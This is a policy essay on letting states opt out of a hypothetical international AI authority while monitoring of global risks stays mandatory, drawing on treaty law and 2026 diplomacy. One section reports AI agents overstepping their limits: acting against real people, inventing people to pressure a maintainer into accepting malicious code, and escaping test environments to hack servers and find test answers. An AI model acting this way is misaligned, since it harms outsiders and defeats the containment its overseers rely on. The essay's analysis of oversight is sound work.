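# National opt-outs from an international AI authority, with mandatory monitoring of global risks

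## The arrangement and the state of international AI oversight

An international AI authority is a body that states empower to set or enforce rules on artificial intelligence, or to use AI to watch for global dangers. Its designers must decide how much power it should have over members' domestic affairs. One option is to let each state opt out by formally excluding named domestic matters from the authority's control, while the authority continues to monitor that state for dangers that would reach other countries. No known treaty or published draft contains this exact arrangement, but its parts exist separately. Some treaties let members exclude certain subjects, several international systems already watch for epidemics or nuclear tests, and researchers and governments have proposed many plans for overseeing AI.

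A hypothetical state, Ruritania, joins the treaty founding such an authority and then opts out for its courts, schools and police. Its judges may draft rulings with AI even if the authority advises against it. Its schools may ban chatbots or give one to every six-year-old, and its police may scan faces in the street. Ruritanians may disagree about these policies, but the authority does not intervene.

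But a company has also built a very large data centre outside the capital to train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general models of its time. If that model helped somebody make a pathogen, or escaped its developer's control and broke into power grids abroad, the harm would fall on people who have no vote in Ruritania. So Ruritania has to tell the authority about the training run, share the results of safety tests and report serious incidents, whatever else it has excluded. It would have to do much the same for an outbreak of a new disease.

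### Jurisdiction and monitoring

Jurisdiction is the legal power to make rules, judge disputes and enforce decisions. A treaty can grant one of these powers without the others. Suppose the authority objected to face-scanning by Ruritania's police. The power to make rules would let it set a maximum error rate for such systems. The power to judge would let it hear a complaint from a man arrested on a false match, and the power to enforce would let it fine Ruritania or order the cameras turned off. Ruritania's opt-out removes all three powers over policing.

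Monitoring means collecting and checking information about a risk. An authority that only monitors may find out that the model in the data centre is good at designing viruses and warn other states, but it cannot order Ruritania to shut the model down.

Because monitoring is mandatory, a state that opts out remains under some jurisdiction, though only over information. If Ruritania must report its large training runs, someone has to make that rule, judge whether Ruritania has followed it, and presumably act if it has not. There is some reason to doubt that the authority could rely instead on what states and companies choose to share. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, reports an objection that Bak-Coleman and others raised about scientific panels on digital technology. They objected that climate researchers have rich data, whereas researchers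 on digital technologies often cannot get the data they need. Much of what a monitor would want to know about a frontier model is held by the company that trained it.

The same review sorts proposed AI institutions into seven models, several of which involve no power to give orders. One is a scientific body that builds consensus, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Mulgan and others have proposed a Global AI Observatory, which would issue no rulings but would keep a standardized database of incidents and a registry of crucial AI systems, and publish an annual report. Other models are bodies that enforce standards or restrictions. The review also leaves open whether AI might need a hybrid with a dual mandate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The arrangement for Ruritania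 would need an unusual hybrid, with wide powers over members that have opted out of nothing and only mandatory monitoring of global risks for those that have opted out.

### Four ways of standing outside

"Opting out" can mean at least four different things, and a state's remaining duties depend on which one it has done.

Ruritania is a member that has declared an exclusion. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows something similar. A party may declare that it does not accept compulsory settlement of certain disputes, including those over sea boundaries and military activities, and it remains a party for every other purpose. The convention's rules on boundaries still bind it, but other parties cannot use the convention's compulsory procedures to take it to a tribunal over the excluded disputes. Ruritania's opt-out goes further because it excludes the authority's rules as well as the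 jurisdiction of its judges. As under the convention, the authority's treaty specifies which matters a member may exclude, and the member keeps all its other duties, including reporting.

A negotiated permanent exemption is superficially similar to a declared exclusion. Denmark has such an exemption from the euro, which the members of the European Union wrote into a protocol in 1992, and the rest of EU law still binds Denmark. But a negotiated exemption belongs to one named state, which got it by bargaining, and that is a hazard for an AI authority. A declared exclusion stays within limits that apply to every state, whereas the duties that remain under a negotiated exemption depend on the bargain, so a state with enough influence (one that hosts several of the leading AI developers, say) might negotiate its way out of the monitoring too.

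States that never join a treaty have no obligations under it, as with India, Israel and Pakistan and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They are still bound by general international law, including the duty not to knowingly allow their territory to be used to harm other states, and by any other obligations they have accepted. India, for example, admits international inspectors to some of its civilian reactors under a separate agreement. An AI authority could monitor such a state from outside its borders, but inside them only as far as the state agreed.

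A state that withdraws from a treaty eventually ends up in nearly the same position as one that never joined. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. A state must still meet its treaty obligations during a notice period, and after leaving it remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member.

Strictly speaking, an opted-out state is one that has declared an exclusion, or that holds an exemption that leaves the monitoring intact. A state that never joined, or that has left, is a non-party. The meaning of "mandatory" monitoring is clear for a member, which agreed to it on joining, but much less clear for a non-party.

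### Two meanings of an international AI authority

"International AI authority" can mean a body that governs AI or one that uses AI to watch for threats to the whole world, whatever their cause. A governing body would set rules for developers, test models and perhaps license large training runs. A monitoring body might run software that compares telescope images night after night, picks out unusual clusters of pneumonia in hospital reports, or checks satellite measurements of methane against what governments declare. The second meaning explains why pandemics, asteroids and climate are candidates, alongside catastrophic AI risk, for mandatory domains, the kinds of risk that no state may exclude from monitoring.

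The roles of governing AI and monitoring global risks overlap. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI capabilities now within reach of states and armed groups can amplify risks in the life sciences, cyberspace and outer space, as Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A pandemic engineered with the help of an AI model would concern both the governing body and the monitoring body.

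It is still useful to distinguish governing AI from monitoring global risks, because a state may have good reason to accept one and refuse the other. Ruritania might be willing to send its disease figures to a body that analyses them with AI, but refuse to let an inspector into its data centre. Or it might accept rules on frontier training but object to a foreign AI system drawing conclusions from its hospital records. The two jobs also don't have to belong to one organization. The World Meteorological Organization, one of the examples in *International AI Institutions*, already monitors weather and climate trends without governing AI. The diplomacy of 2025 and 2026 has been almost entirely about governing AI, so it provides little evidence of whether states would accept a single body monitoring all these hazards.

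### Where governments stand in December 2026

No institution yet has the powers discussed here. The European Union comes closest in one respect, since it has uniform AI rules across its single market, as it told other governments in its statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). But those rules are regional law and give the EU no mandate to monitor the rest of the world. At the global level there are forums, a scientific panel, a new treaty with a modest stated aim, and a series of appeals.

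The main positions were already public at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments there to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Less than a month before that deadline, governments have not done so. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told delegates at the same assembly that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios's *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*.

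The UN nevertheless held the Global Dialogue, the first meeting for all its members dedicated to AI governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplied preliminary findings. The European Union told the meeting that the panel must work free of external pressure, because governments were basing policy on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. The panel gives states a common body of evidence but has no inspectors.

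Ten days later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based there. China had proposed it a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founding members include Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China says the organization's aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. This broad aim does not amount to a right to inspect members or overrule their laws.

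Another group of states made the clearest request for something like an authority. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, was signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and by the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government's release the next day listed 21 countries. The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

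Of the powers distinguished above, this body would have considerable monitoring power, some rule-making power if its standards were binding, and no enforcement power. The signatories commit only to exploring the idea of such a body, and they do not mention opt-outs.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed the call. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), a Slovak agency report on Teraz.sk. Not signing is not the same as opposing, as Le Monde Informatique pointed out in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, and the actions of two non-signatories support this. British prime minister Andy Burnham said in the same week that he wanted to broker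 a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency, and France produced its own text within two months.

That text is the Paris Call of 9 November, which the Dutch government also published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories say frontier models cross borders in "their development, deployment and impact", and cite the September appeal as part of the groundwork. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they list incident reporting and verification among the urgent tasks and commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. But it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign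 Macron's Paris Call*.

Smaller agreements have been no more binding. Three days after Paris, Britain and Norway promised closer dialogue on AI governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

On 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put credible, independent oversight in place. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework he wants as globally inclusive. The next day he told the Security Council that it would involve common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards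 needed to address those risks. This is a request, and a year is a short time to negotiate anything binding.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued at the summit that all countries should get the chance to develop, try out and apply AI on their own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In context, this was mostly a demand for access rather than exemption. Participants proposed shared regional pools of the processors that train and run AI, so that poorer countries would have a basic supply of computing power. Mottley also reported support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A government could consistently hold both views, and the arrangement suits such a government fairly well because it could set its own terms for AI at home while the few models that could hurt everyone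 were monitored jointly.

The American objection is harder to accommodate. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the United States still saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. An opt-out would meet part of Kratsios's objection, since no outside body would decide how American courts or schools use AI. But he rejected global governance as well as centralized control, and a duty to report on frontier training is global governance on most readings. That duty would also fall most heavily on the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. The arrangement can make almost unlimited concessions on domestic matters but none on monitoring, which the American position seems to exclude.

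## What counts as a domestic matter

Ruritania's opt-out covers its domestic matters, so the arrangement's scope depends on what "domestic" means. International lawyers have argued over the word for a century, and the most useful definition comes from a dispute about nationality in North Africa.

### The reserved domain

In November 1921, decrees in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco gave French nationality to some people born there to foreign parents, including British subjects. Britain wanted arbitration. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, replied that international law left the question to the territorial authority alone, so neither a court nor the Council of the League of Nations could take it up. France relied on Article 15(8) of the League's Covenant, which barred the Council from recommending a settlement if it found that a dispute arose from a matter "solely within the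 domestic jurisdiction" of one party. The two governments eventually agreed to ask the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, whether the dispute concerned such a matter.

The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923) defines domestic matters as those that international law does not, in principle, regulate, even if they "may very closely concern the interests of more than one State". Whether a matter is domestic is "an essentially relative question" that "depends upon the development of international relations". Nationality was a domestic matter in 1923, but a state can take a matter out of this category by making promises about it to other states. Britain, which objected to French nationality decrees in the protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco, relied on treaties that it believed limited what France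 could do there. The Court therefore held that the dispute was not solely domestic. It did not rule on whether the decrees were lawful, and Britain and France later settled the Tunisian part by agreement, with neither giving up its legal position.

On this reasoning, harm to other countries does not by itself stop a matter from being domestic. Ruritania's cheap electricity might draw every data centre out of a neighbouring state, and its energy policy would still be domestic if no rule of international law governed it. Even a largely internal matter stops being solely domestic once the state has signed a treaty about it. A state that joins the AI authority and accepts monitoring of frontier training has removed that subject from its reserved domain, at least in relation to the other members. The 1923 opinion therefore leaves the treaty's drafters almost free to choose the boundary between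 domestic and international matters.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter (1945) is the modern version of the rule, and it is vaguer. It forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures by the Security Council. The drafters replaced the Covenant's "solely" with "essentially", dropped the reference to international law and did not say who decides whether a matter is domestic. Under the Covenant, a state's claim that a matter was domestic needed the League Council's agreement. UN bodies have mostly decided the question themselves by proceeding despite objections. In 1946, for example, the General Assembly debated South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin and passed a resolution on it over South Africa's objection.

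Lawyers also disagree about whether "intervene" includes discussion and study or only attempts to dictate. If it means only attempts to dictate, a UN body that collected figures on Ruritania's data centres would not be intervening, though that would be harder to argue if it sent inspectors to them. But Article 2(7) restricts only the UN. An authority set up outside the UN by its own treaty would be limited by that treaty instead.

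### Place, effects and capability

The drafters could define a domestic matter by where the activity takes place, where its effects occur, or what the system could do if it failed or somebody stole it.

The simplest test is place. A matter is Ruritania's if the people, machines and decisions involved are inside Ruritania. This is easy for officials to apply and fits the ordinary idea of sovereignty. But it makes the frontier model in the data centre outside the capital entirely domestic, which defeats the purpose of the monitoring. It also assigns some activities to the wrong state. If the Ruritanian company rents computers across the border, the training run becomes the neighbour's domestic matter, even though the neighbour may know only how much electricity it uses.

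Under an effects test, a matter is domestic if any harm it causes stays within the state. This comes closer to the reason for having an authority, which is spillover, meaning the harm or risk of harm that activity in one state causes in others. But nobody knows where a model's effects will fall until it has had some, which is too late for the worst dangers. Far too much can also count as international under this test, since nearly everything a state does has some effect on its neighbours.

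Under a capability test, a matter is not domestic if the system could do serious harm abroad through failure, misuse or theft, even if it has done none so far. The authority may therefore monitor the unreleased model in Ruritania's data centre, although it has harmed nobody. However, somebody must examine the system before any harm occurs, and the result is an estimate that Ruritania can dispute.

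Existing law already mixes the first two approaches. Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses a place test to cover organizations that use AI systems and are located in the Union. It also covers providers and users in other countries if people use the system's output in the Union, which is an effects test. The Act comes close to a capability test when it adds stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

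### A laboratory test that reached outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it set AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with access to the open internet and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when data started leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped the runs within an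 hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Under a place test, this was about as domestic as AI research can be, because a government was testing software on its own machines for its own security. Under an effects test, the answer depends on what counts as an effect. The agents sent code and messages to strangers on GitHub, a software development platform owned by an American company. If attempts count, the matter stopped being domestic when an agent first acted against somebody abroad, but if only actual harm counts, it remained domestic because the attempts failed. AISI itself says that several attempts failed only narrowly and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

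Under a capability test, the exercise was a matter of international concern before it began, because AISI was about to give a very capable hacking model an open connection and no filters. Anyone applying the test has to consider the model's permissions and task as well as the model itself. AISI stresses that the public cannot get these models in the configuration it tested, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Assessing these factors takes more work than checking how much computing power was used to train the model.

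AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so its agents did not escape. Two companies reported actual escapes the same month, and these exposed a weakness in a legal exemption for research. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. OpenAI said the models had then hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations.

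Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act (reproduced in ETO's collection of AI laws) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions". A test that escapes its intended containment fits neither category well. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give legal certainty.

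*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which predates the incidents, proposes that the Act applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally, unless it developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. Testing before that point arguably remains exempt. This reading would cover a lot of laboratory activity, since companies now use their own unreleased models to write code and do research, but it would not obviously cover a model that escapes during its first tests.

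The Commission is now trying to find out how far the Act reaches. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its AI Office considered the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Among other things, the office asked about effects, namely whether the breaches had hit organizations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings may open this month or slip to January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the exemption.

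A research exemption works like a place test, except that it depends on whether the activity happens inside a laboratory rather than inside a country. If the AI authority's treaty copied it, Ruritania could exclude "research" from monitoring. The authority would then depend on whatever companies chose to publish about the period when people understand a model least and often run it with its safeguards off. According to The Next Web, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one escape "from a corporate blog". Lagodinsky's own view of the danger amounts to a capability test. He told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability", not when a company releases a model to the public.

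### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Suppose the Ruritanian company posts its new model's weights online. The company and its servers are in Ruritania, and the decision to publish was made there, so publication is a domestic matter under a place test. A day later people are running the model in a hundred countries, and the company cannot recall it. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that restricting a model from the EU market might achieve little while it remained available on the internet.

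An effects test gives the opposite result, but it does so for almost everything. A Ruritanian spelling checker would cease to be a domestic matter once a student abroad downloaded it. Real harm may also be very hard to trace. One person strips out the model's safeguards, a second adapts it for breaking into banks, and a third uses it from yet another country. Ruritania can then fairly say that its company was only the first of many contributors to the harm.

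The capability test handles this example better than the other two tests do. Part of the test is what a thief could do with the model, and publication gives every would-be thief a copy. The decision to publish is not a domestic matter if a thief could use the model to cause serious harm abroad, but if a thief could do little with it, Ruritania's company may publish it without telling anyone. The authority could not forbid publication in either case, but it could warn other governments to prepare. It is therefore important for the company to report a dangerous model before publishing it, because a later warning would leave governments no time to prepare before the weights were public.

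In written answers to the Dutch parliament, Aerdts (2026), a state secretary for economic affairs, said that open models were coming close to the most advanced ones, and that a model's abilities come in large part from its harness, the technical infrastructure that gives it tools and organizes its work. Other people can keep improving the harness after the weights are released, so a model that testers cleared in March may be considerably more dangerous in September, even with the same weights. Testers would still have to leave a margin for improvements they cannot yet foresee.

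### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It may not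 remain an isolated case. DW reported that OpenAI also had to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, after a request.

Under a place test the order was domestic, because an American department was instructing an American company. An effects test suggests it was not, because users all over the world lost a service at a few hours' notice. Aerdts confirmed that the Dutch government had received no warning and that Europe had no model of comparable quality. But if losing a service counts as an effect, the Netherlands could claim a say in American security policy, and by the same logic in any American decision to raise a price or close a product. No large state would join on those terms. The 1923 opinion supports a narrower approach, since a matter can closely concern other states and still be domestic. An effects test for this arrangement would have to count danger to other countries but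 not benefits that a state withholds from them.

That distinction is sometimes hard to apply. Mythos 5 was helping selected organizations find flaws in their own software, so cutting them off could have left some of them exposed. According to the Dutch answer, other models can also find such flaws, and harm would come only over time, if companies without access fell behind in finding and repairing them. Still, a government that depended more heavily on a foreign model could argue that losing access to it was itself a danger.

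The order was domestic under a capability test, because an order is not a system that can fail or be stolen. The two models are such systems. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because the company's tests showed that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Whether or not it was minor, other governments would expect to learn through monitoring about a suspected weakness in the safeguards of a model with an enormous number of users abroad. If the arrangement had existed and the United States had opted out, it could have kept its decision about access to itself, but it would have had to report the finding that prompted the decision.

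### Surveillance of a state's own citizens

If Ruritania's police scan faces on Ruritanian streets to find Ruritanian suspects, the practice is domestic under a place test. It is also domestic under an effects test, as long as the police don't target exiles or foreigners. A capability test hardly changes the answer, because the people wrongly jailed if the system fails would be Ruritanians.

Under human rights law, the matter is not Ruritania's alone. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, including by a person's own government. Courts have applied this kind of rule to AI. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police had used facial recognition to identify and find a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro. The European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his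 right to private life and his freedom of expression, even though almost everything in the case happened inside Russia.

The 1923 definition explains the result. Russia had promised other states how it would treat people in its own territory, so the subject was no longer within its reserved domain. None of the three tests captures this, because they concern the location of activities and dangers, and human rights obligations do not depend on location. The treaty should therefore distinguish two meanings of "domestic". Face-scanning may be a domestic matter for the AI authority, which then has no power over it, but an international matter for human rights bodies. A short clause stating that an exclusion does not affect a state's other obligations would stop Ruritania's lawyers from presenting the opt-out as a licence.

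Some people will find it perverse for an authority to watch data centres for hypothetical disasters but ignore the surveillance of a whole population. Human rights bodies already have the job of addressing such surveillance, but this only partly answers the objection, because some states are outside their reach. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, and the Court could decide Glukhin's case only because the events happened before then. The opt-out would leave this existing gap in protection for people in such states. Closing it through the AI authority would mean giving the authority power over policing, which would make the governments with the most to hide the least likely to join.

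The capability test is the most sensible of the three for monitoring. It covers the AISI exercise and the dangerous open model, and leaves the export order and the street cameras to the state. An effects test is still useful as a backstop for incidents that nobody foresaw. But the capability test requires judgements about things that have not happened, and a government under suspicion will judge them differently from its neighbours, so much depends on whose judgement counts.

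### Who decides

When the United States accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it reserved the right to decide for itself which matters were domestic. States that accept this jurisdiction can sue one another without asking for consent each time. The American declaration excluded disputes over matters essentially within domestic jurisdiction, and Senator Tom Connally of Texas had the Senate add the words "as determined by the United States of America". Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. If the United States determined that a dispute was domestic, the Court could not hear it.

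France had a similar clause, and Norway used it against France. France had sued Norway on behalf of French investors who held old Norwegian bonds that, in France's view, entitled them to payment in gold. Norway had no self-judging clause, but acceptances of the Court's jurisdiction are reciprocal, so a defendant may rely on the limits in the other side's declaration. Norway invoked the French clause and classed the bonds as a matter of Norwegian national jurisdiction. In *Norwegian Loans* (1957), the Court held by twelve votes to three that it could not hear the case. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht argued in a separate opinion that the clause was invalid, because a state that decides for itself whether it has an obligation has not accepted one. The same thing soon happened to the United States, which sued Bulgaria for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board. Bulgaria invoked Connally's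 words, and the United States dropped the case in 1960.

A self-judging clause in the AI treaty would make monitoring voluntary. Ruritania could declare its frontier training a domestic matter, and the authority would have to accept this even if every other member thought it absurd. Reciprocity would be a poor remedy. In a lawsuit, it puts the two parties on equal terms, and that prospect may make a government hesitate to write such a clause. In monitoring, it would let other members respond to Ruritania's secrecy by withholding information about their own models, and everyone would know less about the danger. The clause's appeal is political, since the Senate of 1946 wanted one before it would accept a court, and it is hard to imagine today's Senate asking for less from an authority over AI. The treaty could perhaps offer a limited version that let each state judge for itself on subjects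 such as schools or courts, but not in the mandatory domains.

Under Article 298 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a party may exclude some or all of the disputes on a closed list. The list covers sea boundaries, historic bays and titles, military activities, certain law enforcement activities, and disputes that the Security Council is dealing with. If the parties disagree about whether an exclusion covers a dispute, the court or tribunal hearing the case decides under Article 288(4).

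China excluded everything on the list in 2006. The Philippines still brought a case against it in January 2013, over Chinese claims and conduct in the South China Sea. China refused to take part and argued that the case was about sovereignty and sea boundaries. The tribunal considered the exclusions one at a time and read them narrowly. It held that "historic titles" meant claims to sovereignty over an area of sea, and that the exclusion did not apply because China claimed only historic rights to the resources there. China had described its construction of artificial islands as civilian, so the tribunal held that the exclusion for military activities did not cover it. But the tribunal found that a stand-off between Chinese ships and Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal was military, and declined to rule on it. In July 2016 it decided most of the remaining points in favour of the Philippines.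 China called the award null and void and has not complied.

A closed list of exclusions would protect the monitoring far better than a self-judging clause. If Ruritania excluded policing and then described a frontier training run as a police project, a tribunal could examine what the model could do and reject the label. The exclusions would still give the state some real protection, as Second Thomas Shoal shows. But governments also remember that China used every exclusion available and still lost most of the case. A government with a large AI industry may conclude that a tribunal will read any exclusion narrowly, and either stay out or insist on a self-judging clause. The terms that the drafters of 1982 used for sea boundaries still make sense, but a list of AI subjects might need revision every few years, and each revision would need the members' consent.

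Trade law contains a compromise. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held in 2019 that the panel decides whether those circumstances exist and that, if they do, the state has wide freedom to judge what is necessary. The United States has rejected this reading and maintains that the state decides both questions. An AI treaty could divide the decisions as the panel did, but state the division more plainly. A tribunal would decide whether a system could do serious harm abroad, and if it could not, the state alone would decide everything else about it.

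Any tribunal would be slow compared with the pace of AI. The South China Sea tribunal took 33 months to decide which of the Philippine claims it could hear, while the American export controls were imposed and lifted within 18 days. If Ruritania could suspend its reports whenever it disputed the authority's jurisdiction, it could get most of the benefits of a self-judging clause by filing objections. The treaty would therefore need an interim rule that reporting continues until the tribunal decides, perhaps with the disputed information under seal, so that a state that turned out to be right would not already have given away its secrets.

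## Which AI matters a state could exclude

If the treaty has a closed list of exclusions, European law is a good place to start drafting it, because it already exempts two states from some AI rules and certain uses of AI from nearly all of them.

### Ireland, Denmark and the police

The EU AI Act restricts how police use AI. They may not use it to predict whether someone will commit a crime based only on a profile of that person, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data. They may run live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve it first. They also need approval to search recorded footage for a suspect's face.

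None of these rules binds the Danish police, and they bind the Irish police only where Ireland has joined the relevant EU scheme of police or judicial cooperation. The European Commission's *Recital 40* lists the provisions for Ireland, and its *Recital 41* has much the same list for Denmark. Both exemptions rest on protocols to the EU treaties. The law firm William Fry, in *Ireland's AI Act Exemptions*, traces the Irish protocol to a wish, which Britain shared when it was a member, to keep control of cooperation in policing and criminal justice. Ordinary legislation cannot override a protocol, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, could not have removed either exemption.

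Ireland's partial exemption from the EU's AI Act is the closest precedent for Ruritania's opt-out. As far as the Act is concerned, Irish police could scan a crowd without asking a judge. But the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply in Ireland as they do in France, and OpenAI, Google and Meta run their European businesses from Dublin. Providers of these models must test them, assess their systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The exemption can also cover only part of a provision. For example, the ban on sorting people by their biometric data still binds Irish employers.

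The precedent has limits. Both are negotiated exemptions, like Denmark's from the euro, so other members cannot claim them. Ireland and Denmark are also closely integrated into a union with a court and a single market, so neither could easily ignore its remaining duties. The rules they are exempt from mainly protect people within their own borders. Other members lose little when Danish police use facial recognition in Denmark, which probably made the exemptions easier to accept.

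### The EU's exemption for military and security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives every member state an exemption for AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It also leaves member states' own powers over national security unchanged.

The scope of the exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". A targeting program built for an army is outside the Act, but a translation program that the army buys off the shelf is still covered as a commercial product. The exemption covers AI systems and does not mention models, so a frontier model with civilian customers should stay under the Act's rules for models even if the military uses it heavily.

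The limits of these exemptions are unclear. While the Act was still a draft, the civil society group ECNL (2022) asked whether "military purposes" included peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that it is hard to separate national security, which the Act exempts, from public security, which it does not. It also argues that the exemption conflicts with EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a government ordering telecom companies to hand over data could not escape EU law by invoking national security.

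Ruritania would have less reason to argue about the boundary between policing and intelligence if it could exclude both, because nobody would need to decide which service was running the cameras. The boundary that matters for the AI authority is between using AI at home and possessing a model that could do serious harm abroad.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) is the first binding international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius. Article 3 sets the treaty's scope and gives states several ways to limit it.

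National defence is outside the Convention altogether. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says the drafters took this wording from the organization's statute, which keeps defence out of all its work. The exemption for national security is slightly narrower. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The Convention still covers ordinary police work and the use of dual-use systems for purposes other than defence or national security.

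Every party must address the risks that private companies create, but it may choose whether to apply the Convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations of this choice. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A federal state may also adjust its duties to fit its constitution, and Article 34 rules out any other reservation.

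The Convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But Article 25(2) still applies to this research. Under it, the parties exchange information about AI's significant effects on those values, including risks that arise in research. A state can therefore keep its laboratories free of the Convention's rules and still have a duty to tell other states about the risks that arise there. This is a smaller version of the arrangement for Ruritania, but the duty is weak because parties share information "as appropriate" and no inspector checks whether they have.

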